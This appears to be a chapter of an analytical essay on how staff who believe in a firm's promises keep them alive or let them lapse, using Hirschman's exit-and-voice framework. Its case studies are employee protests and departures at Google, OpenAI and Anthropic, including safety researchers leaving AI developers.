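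Sorting seems to be stronger among company executives. Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura, in *The Political Polarization of Corporate America*, used voter registrations to study the top executives of the 1,500 US companies in a broad stock-market index between 2008 and 2022. Executives as a group became more Democratic in those years, which should have made management teams more mixed. But Republicans and Democrats increasingly worked at different firms, which cancelled out 74 percent of the expected mixing. The main cause was turnover, as executives outside their team's majority party were more likely to leave and new executives increasingly belonged to that party.

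Executives decide whether a firm keeps its commitments, but their political party is only a rough guide to whether they believe in them. A Republican and a Democrat may agree entirely about their company's promise to its customers. Losing executives who don't fit may also be bad for business. Fos and colleagues put shareholders' losses around the departures of politically mismatched executives at $238 million, substantially more than for departures of matched ones.

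### Departures that managers arrange

Fos and colleagues found that departures of mismatched executives were more likely than other departures to be involuntary. Managers can also get staff below the top executives to leave without dismissing them. Bolton and colleagues recount how Ryan Zinke, an interior secretary under President Trump, complained that 30 percent of his department's staff were disloyal and reassigned scores of its most experienced executives to less desirable positions. Some civil servants quit in frustration.

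Some technology companies have instead paid dissatisfied staff to leave. The table gives three examples.

| Company | Reason for the offer | Terms | Staff who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange (2020) | The company would no longer engage in activism unrelated to its mission, or debate it at work | Four to six months' pay | About 60, or 5% |
| Basecamp, a small software company (2021) | A ban on political and social discussion on its internal systems | Up to six months' pay | About 20, or a third |
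| Automattic, which runs WordPress.com (2024) | Disagreement over its public and legal dispute with WP Engine, a web-hosting company | $30,000 or six months' pay, whichever was more | 159, or 8.4% |

Some of the people who accepted were not objecting to anything. At the start-ups' average turnover of 13 percent a year, 6 or 7 percent of staff would leave within six months anyway, and anyone already planning to go had good reason to take the money. The Coinbase and Automattic figures are therefore weak evidence of how many people disagreed with management, but ordinary turnover cannot explain why Basecamp lost a third of its staff.

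Some objectors will also have stayed. An employee with another job waiting gains half a year's salary by accepting such an offer, even if she objects only mildly. Someone who objects strongly but cannot find similar work, or whose visa depends on the job, may have to refuse. Managers may therefore be wrong to assume that everyone who turned down the money agrees with them.

None of the three companies made its offer in order to break a promise to the public. But managers who wanted to drop a costly commitment could announce the change and pay employees who believed in the commitment to leave, which would remove much of the opposition within weeks. Managers who wanted to keep a commitment could do the same with employees who resented its cost.

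### When the keenest leave first

When a firm or other organization gets worse, its customers or members can leave or complain, which Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave and would also have complained most effectively. In one of his examples, a public school declines and the parents who care most about education move their children to nearby private schools, so the public school loses the people most likely to have made it improve.

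A firm that begins to neglect a promise could lose most of the staff who would report the neglect, even if few people resign. Suppose five of its 100 engineers would notice and report a skipped safety test. If three of them resign over the first skipped test, the firm loses 3 percent of its engineers but 60 percent of those who would have reported the second one.

Whether employees who believe in a firm's promise leave first depends on where they can go. Demanding parents can often pay for a better school, but these employees have to find another firm that keeps the promise. If all the competitors have dropped it too, they won't find one, even if they can get better pay by moving.

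Hirschman also considered harms that people cannot escape by leaving. Parents who choose a private school still live in a community where most people went to the public one. An employee who thinks her firm's product endangers the public is still a member of the public after she resigns. She may stay because she fears that things would get worse without her. The formula for federal officials also implies that she may stay, as long as she has some influence.

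People who stay and object can easily overestimate their influence. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could then discount them. The officials may have felt they were restraining the policy, while their presence mostly reassured everyone that the administration had heard the other side.

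In Hirschman's account, loyalty delays exit. Loyal members stay for a time, hoping the organization will recover, and are more willing to work for that recovery. He thought loyalty was most useful when a similar organization was nearby, because without it the keenest members would leave before anyone had tried to put things right. By this reasoning, loyalty matters a great deal in an industry where an engineer can move to a competitor across the street.

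Money can delay exit too, but it doesn't encourage people to speak up. Many start-ups give employees stock options they can use only after several years, and Baron and colleagues suggest these keep people from leaving as the date approaches. An employee waiting for her options has a reason to stay and to avoid annoying her managers.

### Quitting that spreads

One departure can lead to others. David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter (1986) studied who talked to whom in three fast-food restaurants and found that departures clustered among people with similar positions in the communication network. Will Felps and colleagues (2009) studied 45 branches of a bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality company. They found that people were more likely to quit if their co-workers were looking for other jobs or had few ties keeping them in their current ones, even after allowing for the employee's own ties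 and job search.

Colleagues share managers and working conditions, so their departures would cluster somewhat even if nobody influenced anyone else. Statistical controls reduce this effect but cannot remove it. These studies were also about ordinary quitting, and a bank clerk who follows a friend to a better job may have no convictions about either employer.

If people do influence one another, small differences between them can have large effects. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model of riots, which applies equally well to resignations. Suppose a firm has ten believers. One will resign whatever the others do, another will resign once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on up to the last, who will resign only after the other nine. All ten will leave. Now suppose the believer who was waiting for one departure waits for two instead. The first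 person resigns and nobody follows, so the firm loses one believer instead of ten, even though the group is almost exactly as willing to leave as before.

Departures can also encourage other people to stay. In a president's first year, when departures among senior officials rose, the managers just below them became slightly less likely to leave. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these managers were hoping for promotion. The effect was largest in the grade immediately below the senior service, which supports this explanation. When a boss resigns over a broken promise, a subordinate who believed in that promise may therefore be able to get the boss's job by keeping quiet.

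When colleagues who believe in a firm's promise leave, an employee who stays may also stop believing in it. In a 1985 study of fast-food restaurants, Krackhardt and Porter found that employees whose friends had quit became more satisfied with their jobs and more committed to the employer. This may be because people who see friends leave have to justify to themselves why they are staying, or because the friends had been complaining.

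Once the people who object have gone, turnover may fall below normal. In the fifth year of a presidency, senior officials in mismatched agencies were about 2 percentage points less likely to leave than those in other agencies. Bolton and colleagues suggest that political appointees may have come to trust these officials and given them more power, or that people who worked better with the administration may have replaced those who left early. Low turnover at a firm may therefore mean that it has kept its promises or that the people who objected left years ago.

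### The threat to leave

Hirschman thought that exit can weaken voice, but that the possibility of exit can also strengthen it if people don't leave too soon. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave.

Suppose a firm would gain $12 million by breaking a promise. Thirty employees tell managers that they will resign if it does, and replacing each of them would cost $500,000. If the managers believe all 30, they expect the breach to cost $15 million and keep the promise. If they think only 70 percent will leave, they expect it to cost $10.5 million and break the promise. They will also break it if ten of the 30 have already left over an earlier disappointment, because replacing the other 20 would cost only $10 million.

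But the ten who left may have made the remaining 20 believers' threat to resign more credible. Suppose the firm would gain $8 million by breaking the promise, and each resignation would cost it $500,000. If managers think that 70 percent of the 20 would resign, they expect to lose $7 million and break the promise. If the earlier departures have convinced them that 95 percent would, they expect to lose $9.5 million and keep it. A resignation is more likely to have this effect if the person gives her reason, because managers learn little from a believer who mentions only new opportunities.

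Losing staff can be expensive. In data from 54 of the Silicon Valley start-ups, Baron and colleagues found that higher turnover was followed by slower revenue growth. They estimated that a firm with revenue of about $16 million two years later would have had about $13 million if its turnover had been 10 percentage points higher. Some of this may be because people leave firms they expect to do badly. These firms also faced an acute shortage of engineers, and turnover is much less of a risk for an employer that can easily replace its staff.

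In a December 2026 essay for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Rob Wiblin argues for putting this kind of pressure on AI companies. He wants employees to object loudly when their company behaves badly, and sometimes to quit and criticize it in public. He thinks this works partly because many people at these companies want to do the right thing, and also because the companies are afraid their staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit the people they need. He considers the results so far remarkable given the modest effort people have put in.

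The essay is advocacy, and one of its main examples gives the argument only limited support. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law that would have blocked various kinds of state regulation of AI companies. After fierce criticism online, the company promised to rewrite that part. According to Wiblin, the changes it has offered would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but would not let them halt the training or release of a dangerous model, the power he cares about most. He urges Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure. But the criticism he describes was largely public, so it is hard to know how much of the concession came from fear of losing staff.

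A threat to resign is most powerful when people make it together. In Granovetter's model, the ten believers cannot act as a group because each waits to see what the others do. A joint letter avoids this problem by letting each person promise to leave on the condition that the others do too. It also lets managers see how many people they could lose.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than nine in ten employees signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The board's legal duty was to OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the employees had used their leverage against the body responsible for holding the company to its central commitment. Many believed that they were saving the mission, but many also owned shares that they expected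 to sell soon at a high price, and readers of the letter could not tell which mattered more to them.

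## Which commitments staff keep alive

The mechanisms described so far imply that staff are most likely to hold a firm to a commitment if many of them believe in it, if the firm would struggle to replace them, if they can see a breach when it happens, and if keeping the promise requires little sacrifice from them.

The number of staff who share a belief matters because newcomers who don't share it can soon outnumber them, even if nobody leaves. The scarcity of replacements matters because a firm that can easily find people who like its new course has little to fear from staff who dislike it. The visibility of a breach matters because staff who don't know about it go on working as before, as in the version of Besley and Ghatak's example where the firm cheats in secret.

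The cost to staff of defending a commitment is easiest to see when they own shares. If dropping a promise would raise a firm's value by 10 percent, an employee with $2 million in shares gives up $200,000 by defending it. She may also risk her job if managers punish people who object.

Three well-known disputes at AI developers show how these conditions work in practice. They aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often staff prevail.

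### Google and military work

Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help select targets. According to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, concern among staff grew after an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to the work in an internal blog post. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google should not be in the business of war. Castelino (2018) reports in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that a dozen employees then resigned and a second petition followed. By early June Google had decided not to renew the contract.

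It then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

All four conditions were favourable in 2018, although the protesters were a small minority. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 85,000 employees, so fewer than one in twenty signed. But the signers included some of the company's top technical people, and they had learned from the blog post what Google was doing.

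Giving up the contract also cost employees almost nothing. The Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* puts the contract's value at $9 million, or possibly $15 million over 18 months, when the company's yearly revenue was $110 billion. If Alphabet's share price had risen in proportion to the extra revenue, an employee with $1 million in shares would have gained about $90. At the invented replacement cost of $500,000 per person used earlier, losing 1 percent of the people who signed would have cost Google $20 million, more than the contract was worth.

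Some managers had hoped that Maven would lead to much larger military contracts. Turner (2026) recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the pledge led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018.

The pledge lasted more than six years, and employees could cite it. TIME reported that staff at Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, circulated a letter in 2024 arguing that military work went against the AI principles. But managers had become less tolerant of protest, and that same year Google fired more than two dozen employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

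In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement and argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. When the next dispute over military work came, the principles no longer contained a promise on weapons. Staff could still appeal to a narrower pledge. Turner notes that DeepMind, as an organization, had publicly pledged in 2018 to oppose lethal autonomous weapons.

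### The 2026 agreement

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the terms. On 27 April Google accepted them too, for classified work.

Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the deal's main terms, under which Google's models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation.

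Hundreds of employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse all classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the letter on the day Google signed. The table compares this protest with the earlier one.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main letter | About 4,000 | About 600, later about 1,000 |
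| As a share of Alphabet's 2018 workforce | 4.7% | 0.7%, later 1.2% |
| Resignations | At least 12 | At least 4 by the end of October |
| Time from letter to Google's decision | About two months | None |
| Result | Google let the contract end | Google kept the agreement |

The true shares for 2026 are smaller, because Alphabet has grown substantially since 2018. If its workforce has doubled, 1,000 signatures would be 0.6 percent of the staff. Belief in the old pledge did not necessarily fall by the same proportion. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had never heard of the deal, and some had never heard of the letter. Support may have been much stronger among the people who build the models. Turner collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division in a day or two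 for an earlier petition against such a deal.

Staff found it harder to see what the company was doing. Senior managers had repeatedly told them that Google wouldn't accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Transformer, and employees learned of the deal from news stories shared in group chats. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in an internal newsletter expressing support for "lawful use" of AI, without mentioning a contract.

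Organizing had also become harder. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2026 Turner worked around this by posting about the Pentagon's demands in a DeepMind discussion channel. He then privately contacted the people who had reacted with a heart to tell them about his petition.

Even a well-informed employee will have trouble detecting misuse now that the agreement is in force. Classified military networks are cut off from Google's own, so the company can see little of what the Pentagon does with its models. In 2018 an engineer could find out about a project and tell her colleagues, but the staff who could object to the contract's terms in 2026 may never learn whether the Pentagon has used Gemini to choose targets.

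Refusing also looked much riskier than in 2018, both for Google and for its staff. Google could see what the Pentagon had done to Anthropic, and other suppliers had already agreed to similar terms. Layoffs across the industry had made it more dangerous for staff to antagonize an employer. Laura Nolan added that managers hoped AI might replace some engineers, which would make threats to resign less worrying.

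### One person who might have been enough

Turner, who did safety research at DeepMind, thought a large protest would fail. He guessed that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had personally signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

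Turner avoided a plan that depended on several senior people threatening to leave together. He thought Pichai could break up such a group by offering its members retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would doubt that their resignations could change anything. A plan that depends on one person avoids this problem but fails if that person decides not to act.

Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon while Google officially stayed silent, but he didn't publicly threaten to resign. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean didn't threaten it privately either, but Pichai may have heard such a threat and signed anyway. Dean left Google in August 2026, more than three months after it signed the contract and too late to affect the terms. Turner notes that no public information links his departure to the deal.

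The brief and the memory of Maven had some effect outside the company. In March the *New York Times*, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had withdrawn in 2018 and might do so again. The earlier protest was still affecting Google's business eight years later, and it may also have given managers a commercial reason to show that their staff could no longer stop a contract.

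Turner also tried to turn the staff's convictions into a rule. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body under the chief scientist. Managers could have overruled this body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have had to disclose it. The proposal would have made breaches visible without requiring anyone to leak or resign. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to assess it, but Turner never received their assessment.

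### The resignations at Google

Turner resigned in June without another job to go to. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Android phones, resigned the same month. Two more DeepMind employees, the researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori, followed in October. Mint reports that Kirsch considered Google's oversight too weak for military and classified work.

They were troubled by more than the former pledge. Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, quotes Mayrhofer's complaint that Google had also quietly abandoned its goal of becoming carbon-neutral. Liguori objected to Google's work for Israel as well as for the Pentagon. Turner had begun to consider leaving in February, and thinks he would have left within a few months even if Google hadn't signed.

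These people had no obvious influence over the contract. Liguori, for example, used AI to help electricity grids route power. By August Google was struggling to keep some of its most valuable researchers, and Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). But the researchers whose departure worried Google most had gone to competing laboratories, and Axios doesn't suggest that they left because of the Pentagon.

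Liguori had stayed for a year to organize before she gave up on petitions. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* in HR NEWS. A strike would put pressure on managers while keeping believers on the staff. In May, DeepMind workers had asked Google to recognize their union, restore the weapons pledge, set up independent ethical oversight and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The right to refuse work would have let an engineer act on her beliefs without giving up her salary.

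Google says it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Kirsch says staff are afraid to speak because their contracts forbid public criticism of the company. Both could be true, because a private complaint channel doesn't help an employee who wants the public to know about a breach.

Google kept some of its old restraint about weapons work. Turner reports that it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. The company may still refuse work that is plainly about weapons while supplying general-purpose models that a customer could use for weapons.

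### OpenAI's staff against its board

Staff who are hard to replace can also use their power to defeat a commitment. OpenAI had promised to put its mission, ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, ahead of profit, and had given a nonprofit board control of the company for that purpose. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. It said he had not been consistently candid with the directors, which had hindered their ability to carry out their responsibilities, but gave no examples.

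More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed the letter threatening to move to Microsoft. They accused the directors of not caring about the mission or the employees. They also complained that the board had told executives that letting the company collapse might be consistent with the mission.

That remark was a reasonable reading of the board's duty. If a mission really comes before a company, the directors must be willing to sacrifice the company in some circumstances. Most of the staff either rejected this idea or saw no reason to think that such circumstances had arisen. It is impossible to tell which, because the board's silence left few people able to judge whether Altman's conduct before his dismissal had endangered the mission.

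It is also hard to say what the employees were defending. They can't have cared chiefly about OpenAI as a legal entity, since they were threatening to leave en masse. And the letter gives no sign that many of them valued the nonprofit's control for its own sake, since Microsoft, where they threatened to go, was a for-profit company with no nonprofit board above it. They may have believed the mission depended on keeping the team together under Altman, wherever it worked. Or they may have been bluffing, and expected the board to give way before anyone had to move.

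Loyalty to colleagues is a more convincing explanation, and it fits the staff's motto that OpenAI was nothing without its people. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had helped dismiss Altman, regretted doing so and signed the letter. Once several hundred people had signed, anyone who refused might have seemed willing to let the company collapse and their colleagues lose their jobs.

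The employees also had a financial reason to sign, since the company's collapse could have made their shares worthless. They risked very little by signing, because Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them.

Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, describes the staff Altman kept as divided between researchers still dedicated to the original nonprofit mission and people who wanted to sell the technology quickly. The letter obscured that division for a while. By September 2024, OpenAI was planning to remove the nonprofit's control. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had shared the motto during the crisis, was leaving. Altman described her exit and those of two other research leaders as amicable.

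Staff did not protest that plan on anything like the scale of the 2023 letter. This suggests that the nonprofit's authority mattered less to them than Altman's job had, but the comparison is imperfect because more than half of the employees had joined since the crisis, and a gradual legal change gives people no single moment at which to threaten to leave.

OpenAI's staff were numerous, united and almost impossible to replace, yet the commitment they had the power to protect did not prevail. They stood to lose a great deal by accepting the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman, and most of them didn't see the dismissal as a defence of the mission.

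### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and Anthropic has long recruited people who share that concern. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that promise. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

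The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace. The new policy relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular reports about the risks of its models. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long defended building very capable systems as part of a "race to the top", in which the leading company's safety methods spread to the others.

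Anthropic saw no public revolt comparable to those at Google and OpenAI. It had been unusually good at keeping its staff. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80 percent of those it hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure dates from May 2025, so it shows that many early employees were still there not long before the change, but not how they reacted to it.

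Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, wrote an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December 2026. He wrote that Anthropic keeps advancing the most capable AI largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead the race. He feared that this gave its staff a constant incentive to think badly of competitors, especially OpenAI and Altman. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relays Business Insider's account of the letter in *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*.

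If he is right, employees who joined to make AI safer had come to think that staying ahead was the safe course. They could see the end of the pause promise as a correction rather than a betrayal, because a pause might let people they trusted less take the lead. Their distrust of competitors would then have weakened the promise more than any loss of interest in safety did.

Zarkesh recalled that he used to describe the company's culture as a "hive mind". Schneider had warned that people with similar outlooks may together misjudge what is happening outside their organization. After Zarkesh left and talked to hundreds of people in the AI industry and the media, he came to think he had been "far too cynical" about Altman, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

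He praised Anthropic for attracting altruistic people and for its research and its work on regulation, and he did not accuse his former colleagues of greed or indifference. His letter is only one person's account, written after he had lost confidence that the company made the world better. Press reports of the letter concern relations between competitors and don't mention the pause promise, so the letter supports this explanation only indirectly.

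Employees may instead have disliked the change but stayed because their shares were becoming very valuable, or because they thought Anthropic was still better than the alternatives. Many may have joined for its general mission without caring much about this promise. Amodei attributes the company's success in keeping people to their "alignment with the mission", which is compatible with all of these explanations.

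### How a promise can change while believers stay

Suppose 80 of a firm's 100 employees want above all to prevent an AI catastrophe, and 60 of those 80 support a promise to pause. Fifty support it because they think pausing would make a catastrophe less likely, and the other ten because they think the firm should keep its word. Managers then persuade the fifty that a pause would only help competitors who are more reckless.

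Support for the promise falls from 60 people to ten, though nobody has left and all 80 are as worried about catastrophe as before. A survey that measured only their concern for safety would show no change. Only those ten ever believed in the promise itself. The other fifty valued it as a means to something else, so their support depended on an argument they could come to reject.

Google's AI principles changed meaning in a similar way. Hassabis told staff that the principles "haven't changed", although the list of forbidden applications was gone. Turner reports Hassabis's standard as whether "the benefits substantially outweigh the harms". People can apply that standard sincerely and still approve almost anything, because they weigh benefits against harms only after they know what the company stands to gain. Turner objects that a real principle has to bind people before they are tempted to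 abandon it.

Hassabis and several other senior people at Google had also personally pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They could stay after the 2026 agreement if they took "support" to mean building weapons, but not supplying a general-purpose model to a customer who might use it in such weapons. Turner thinks this reading is an evasion, but it does allow people to stay in their jobs and still believe they are honoring the pledge.

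Some promises leave less room for this. In February 2026, the same month it dropped the pause promise, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, at great risk to its business. Turner cites the refusal as proof that a company can stand firm under pressure, but doesn't mention the dropped promise. Anthropic had much the same staff and leaders in both cases, so the difference probably lies in the promises.

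The limits on military use were already in a contract and named particular uses, so everyone at the company would have known if it had removed them. The pause promise depended on judgements about how dangerous a model was and whether the safeguards were good enough. There was also a serious argument that breaking the promise would serve its purpose, and it is harder to make that argument for helping a government watch its own citizens. How much the staff influenced either decision is unknown, and Amodei might have refused the Pentagon even if few of his employees had cared.

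A company may still show some restraint after reinterpreting a promise. In early December 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would take several measures to slow development of its next model for safety reasons. An employee who had accepted the new policy could cite this as evidence that the company still meant what it said about safety. But the old promise would have required a pause if safeguards were inadequate, while the new policy gives the company's leaders much more freedom to decide when to slow down and by how much.

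## Departures of safety staff from AI developers

An AI developer's safety staff study or reduce the risks of its systems, so they are well placed to notice when it neglects a promise about safety. Dozens have left since 2020, many with a public warning. Journalists often group them with other employees who gave similar warnings when they left and with researchers whom a company dismissed. The table lists these groups separately and leaves out two cases already discussed, the resignations over military work at Google DeepMind and Shaya Zarkesh's departure from Anthropic.

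| Date | Who | Employer and job | How they left | Reason given | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2020 | Dario Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI; research, safety and policy | Resigned | To pursue their own vision | Founded Anthropic |
| Apr. 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI; safety and reasoning research | Dismissed | OpenAI alleged leaks | – |
| Apr. 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI; governance research | Resigned | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Forecasting nonprofit |
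| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI; chief scientist | Resigned | A personal project | Own start-up |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI; head of alignment | Resigned | Safety came second to products | Anthropic |
| Oct. 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI; adviser on AGI readiness | Resigned | Wanted independence | Nonprofit policy work |
| Feb. 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic; head of Safeguards Research | Resigned | Nothing specific | Planned to study poetry |
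| Feb. 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI; economist | Resigned | Advertising in ChatGPT | – |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI; head of safety systems | Left during a reorganization | – | – |
| Aug. 2026 | Joe Benton | Anthropic; safety team | Resigned | Companies underinvest in safety | METR, an outside evaluator |
| Sept. 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic; pretraining, not safety | Resigned | Companies are racing to superintelligence | – |
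| About 1 Oct. 2026 | Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang | OpenAI; safety research | Dismissed | OpenAI alleged mishandling of sensitive information, which they dispute | – |
| About 1 Oct. 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI; safety reports | Resigned | Launches leave too little room for care | – |
| Oct. 2026 | Virtue AI's founders and staff | Meta; AI security | Let go | Meta cited clashing work styles | – |

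### The founders of Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. It wished them well and said their new project, which became Anthropic, would probably involve less product development and more research. The group included Daniela Amodei, who had run safety and policy, and Jack Clark, the policy director. Others had mainly built large language models, so only some of the founders were safety staff in the narrow sense.

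Dario Amodei explained his departure from OpenAI in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In Hirschman's terms, he had tried voice and decided that exit would achieve more.

The founders' exit also gave the colleagues who stayed a new option. From 2021, an OpenAI researcher who thought the company careless could move to a competitor in the same city that did similar work and claimed to take the risks more seriously.

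### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways for people to control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of its existing computing resources and aimed to solve the problem within four years (Hetzner 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). The team's co-leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned within hours of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team that Friday.

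Leike blamed the company, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also said that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had been "struggling for compute" (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). OpenAI said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Later press reports said that the team never received the 20 percent of compute it had been promised.

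Few of the other departures involve such a specific promise. OpenAI had named a figure, the people it had promised it to said they were short of computing power, and the team's leaders were gone within a year. Yet Sutskever, who had led the same team, left with warm words. He called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.)

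Polite farewells from that period are hard to interpret, because OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticize it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. It dropped the rule in May 2024 after journalists reported it. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and was prepared to lose his shares to say so.

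By mid-May, Transformer had counted eight recent departures among people known for their concern about AI safety. William Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team in February, Ryan Lowe left in March, and Kokotajlo and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe left in April. Sutskever and Leike followed. OpenAI had dismissed the other two, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov.

Four of the eight (Aschenbrenner, O'Keefe, Kokotajlo and Leike) appear not to have signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Leike did call on the board to resign, so not signing didn't necessarily mean supporting the board. Still, the four differed from most of their colleagues months before they left.

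Transformer also looked at the ten people, apart from administrators and communications staff, who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for superalignment research. Only three still worked at OpenAI five months later. One of the three, Collin Burns, had left by August.

### Kokotajlo's count

The most widely quoted figure comes from an interview with Kokotajlo in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by late August 2024. That is a loss of about 47 percent, most of it within about eight months.

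The figure is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left. He still had friends at the company, but Goldman gives no figure from OpenAI for comparison. The estimate covers people concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful systems, but not those who worked on the safety of existing products. Some Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, so closing the team did not end all the research.

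The total depends on who counts as safety staff. Goldman names ten people who left, including Sutskever and Leike. Transformer's list adds six more, for a total of 16, which is two more than Kokotajlo's figures imply. His figures were approximate, and Transformer probably used a broader definition of safety staff than he did. For example, Izmailov had moved from superalignment to research on reasoning before OpenAI dismissed him, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

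Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he did not claim to know everyone's reasons. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", not as a coordinated protest like the threatened mass resignation of 2023.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is also on the list, gave a different reason for leaving. He moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that he was not leaving because of any lack of support for that research at OpenAI. The count therefore doesn't distinguish Schulman, who praised the company, from a man who left because he had lost trust in it.

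OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee in May and appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. A committee with authority over launches might protect some promises better than a dozen researchers could, although neither step replaced the researchers.

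Kokotajlo complained partly about a promise that OpenAI had never put in a contract. When he joined in 2022, he understood the plan to be that AI developers would test for long-term risks and make voluntary commitments about what to do if a system became dangerous. Governments could then model laws on those commitments. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and he called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan.

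He and Saunders wrote in a letter about the bill that they had joined OpenAI because they wanted to make its powerful systems safe, and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* quotes the letter.

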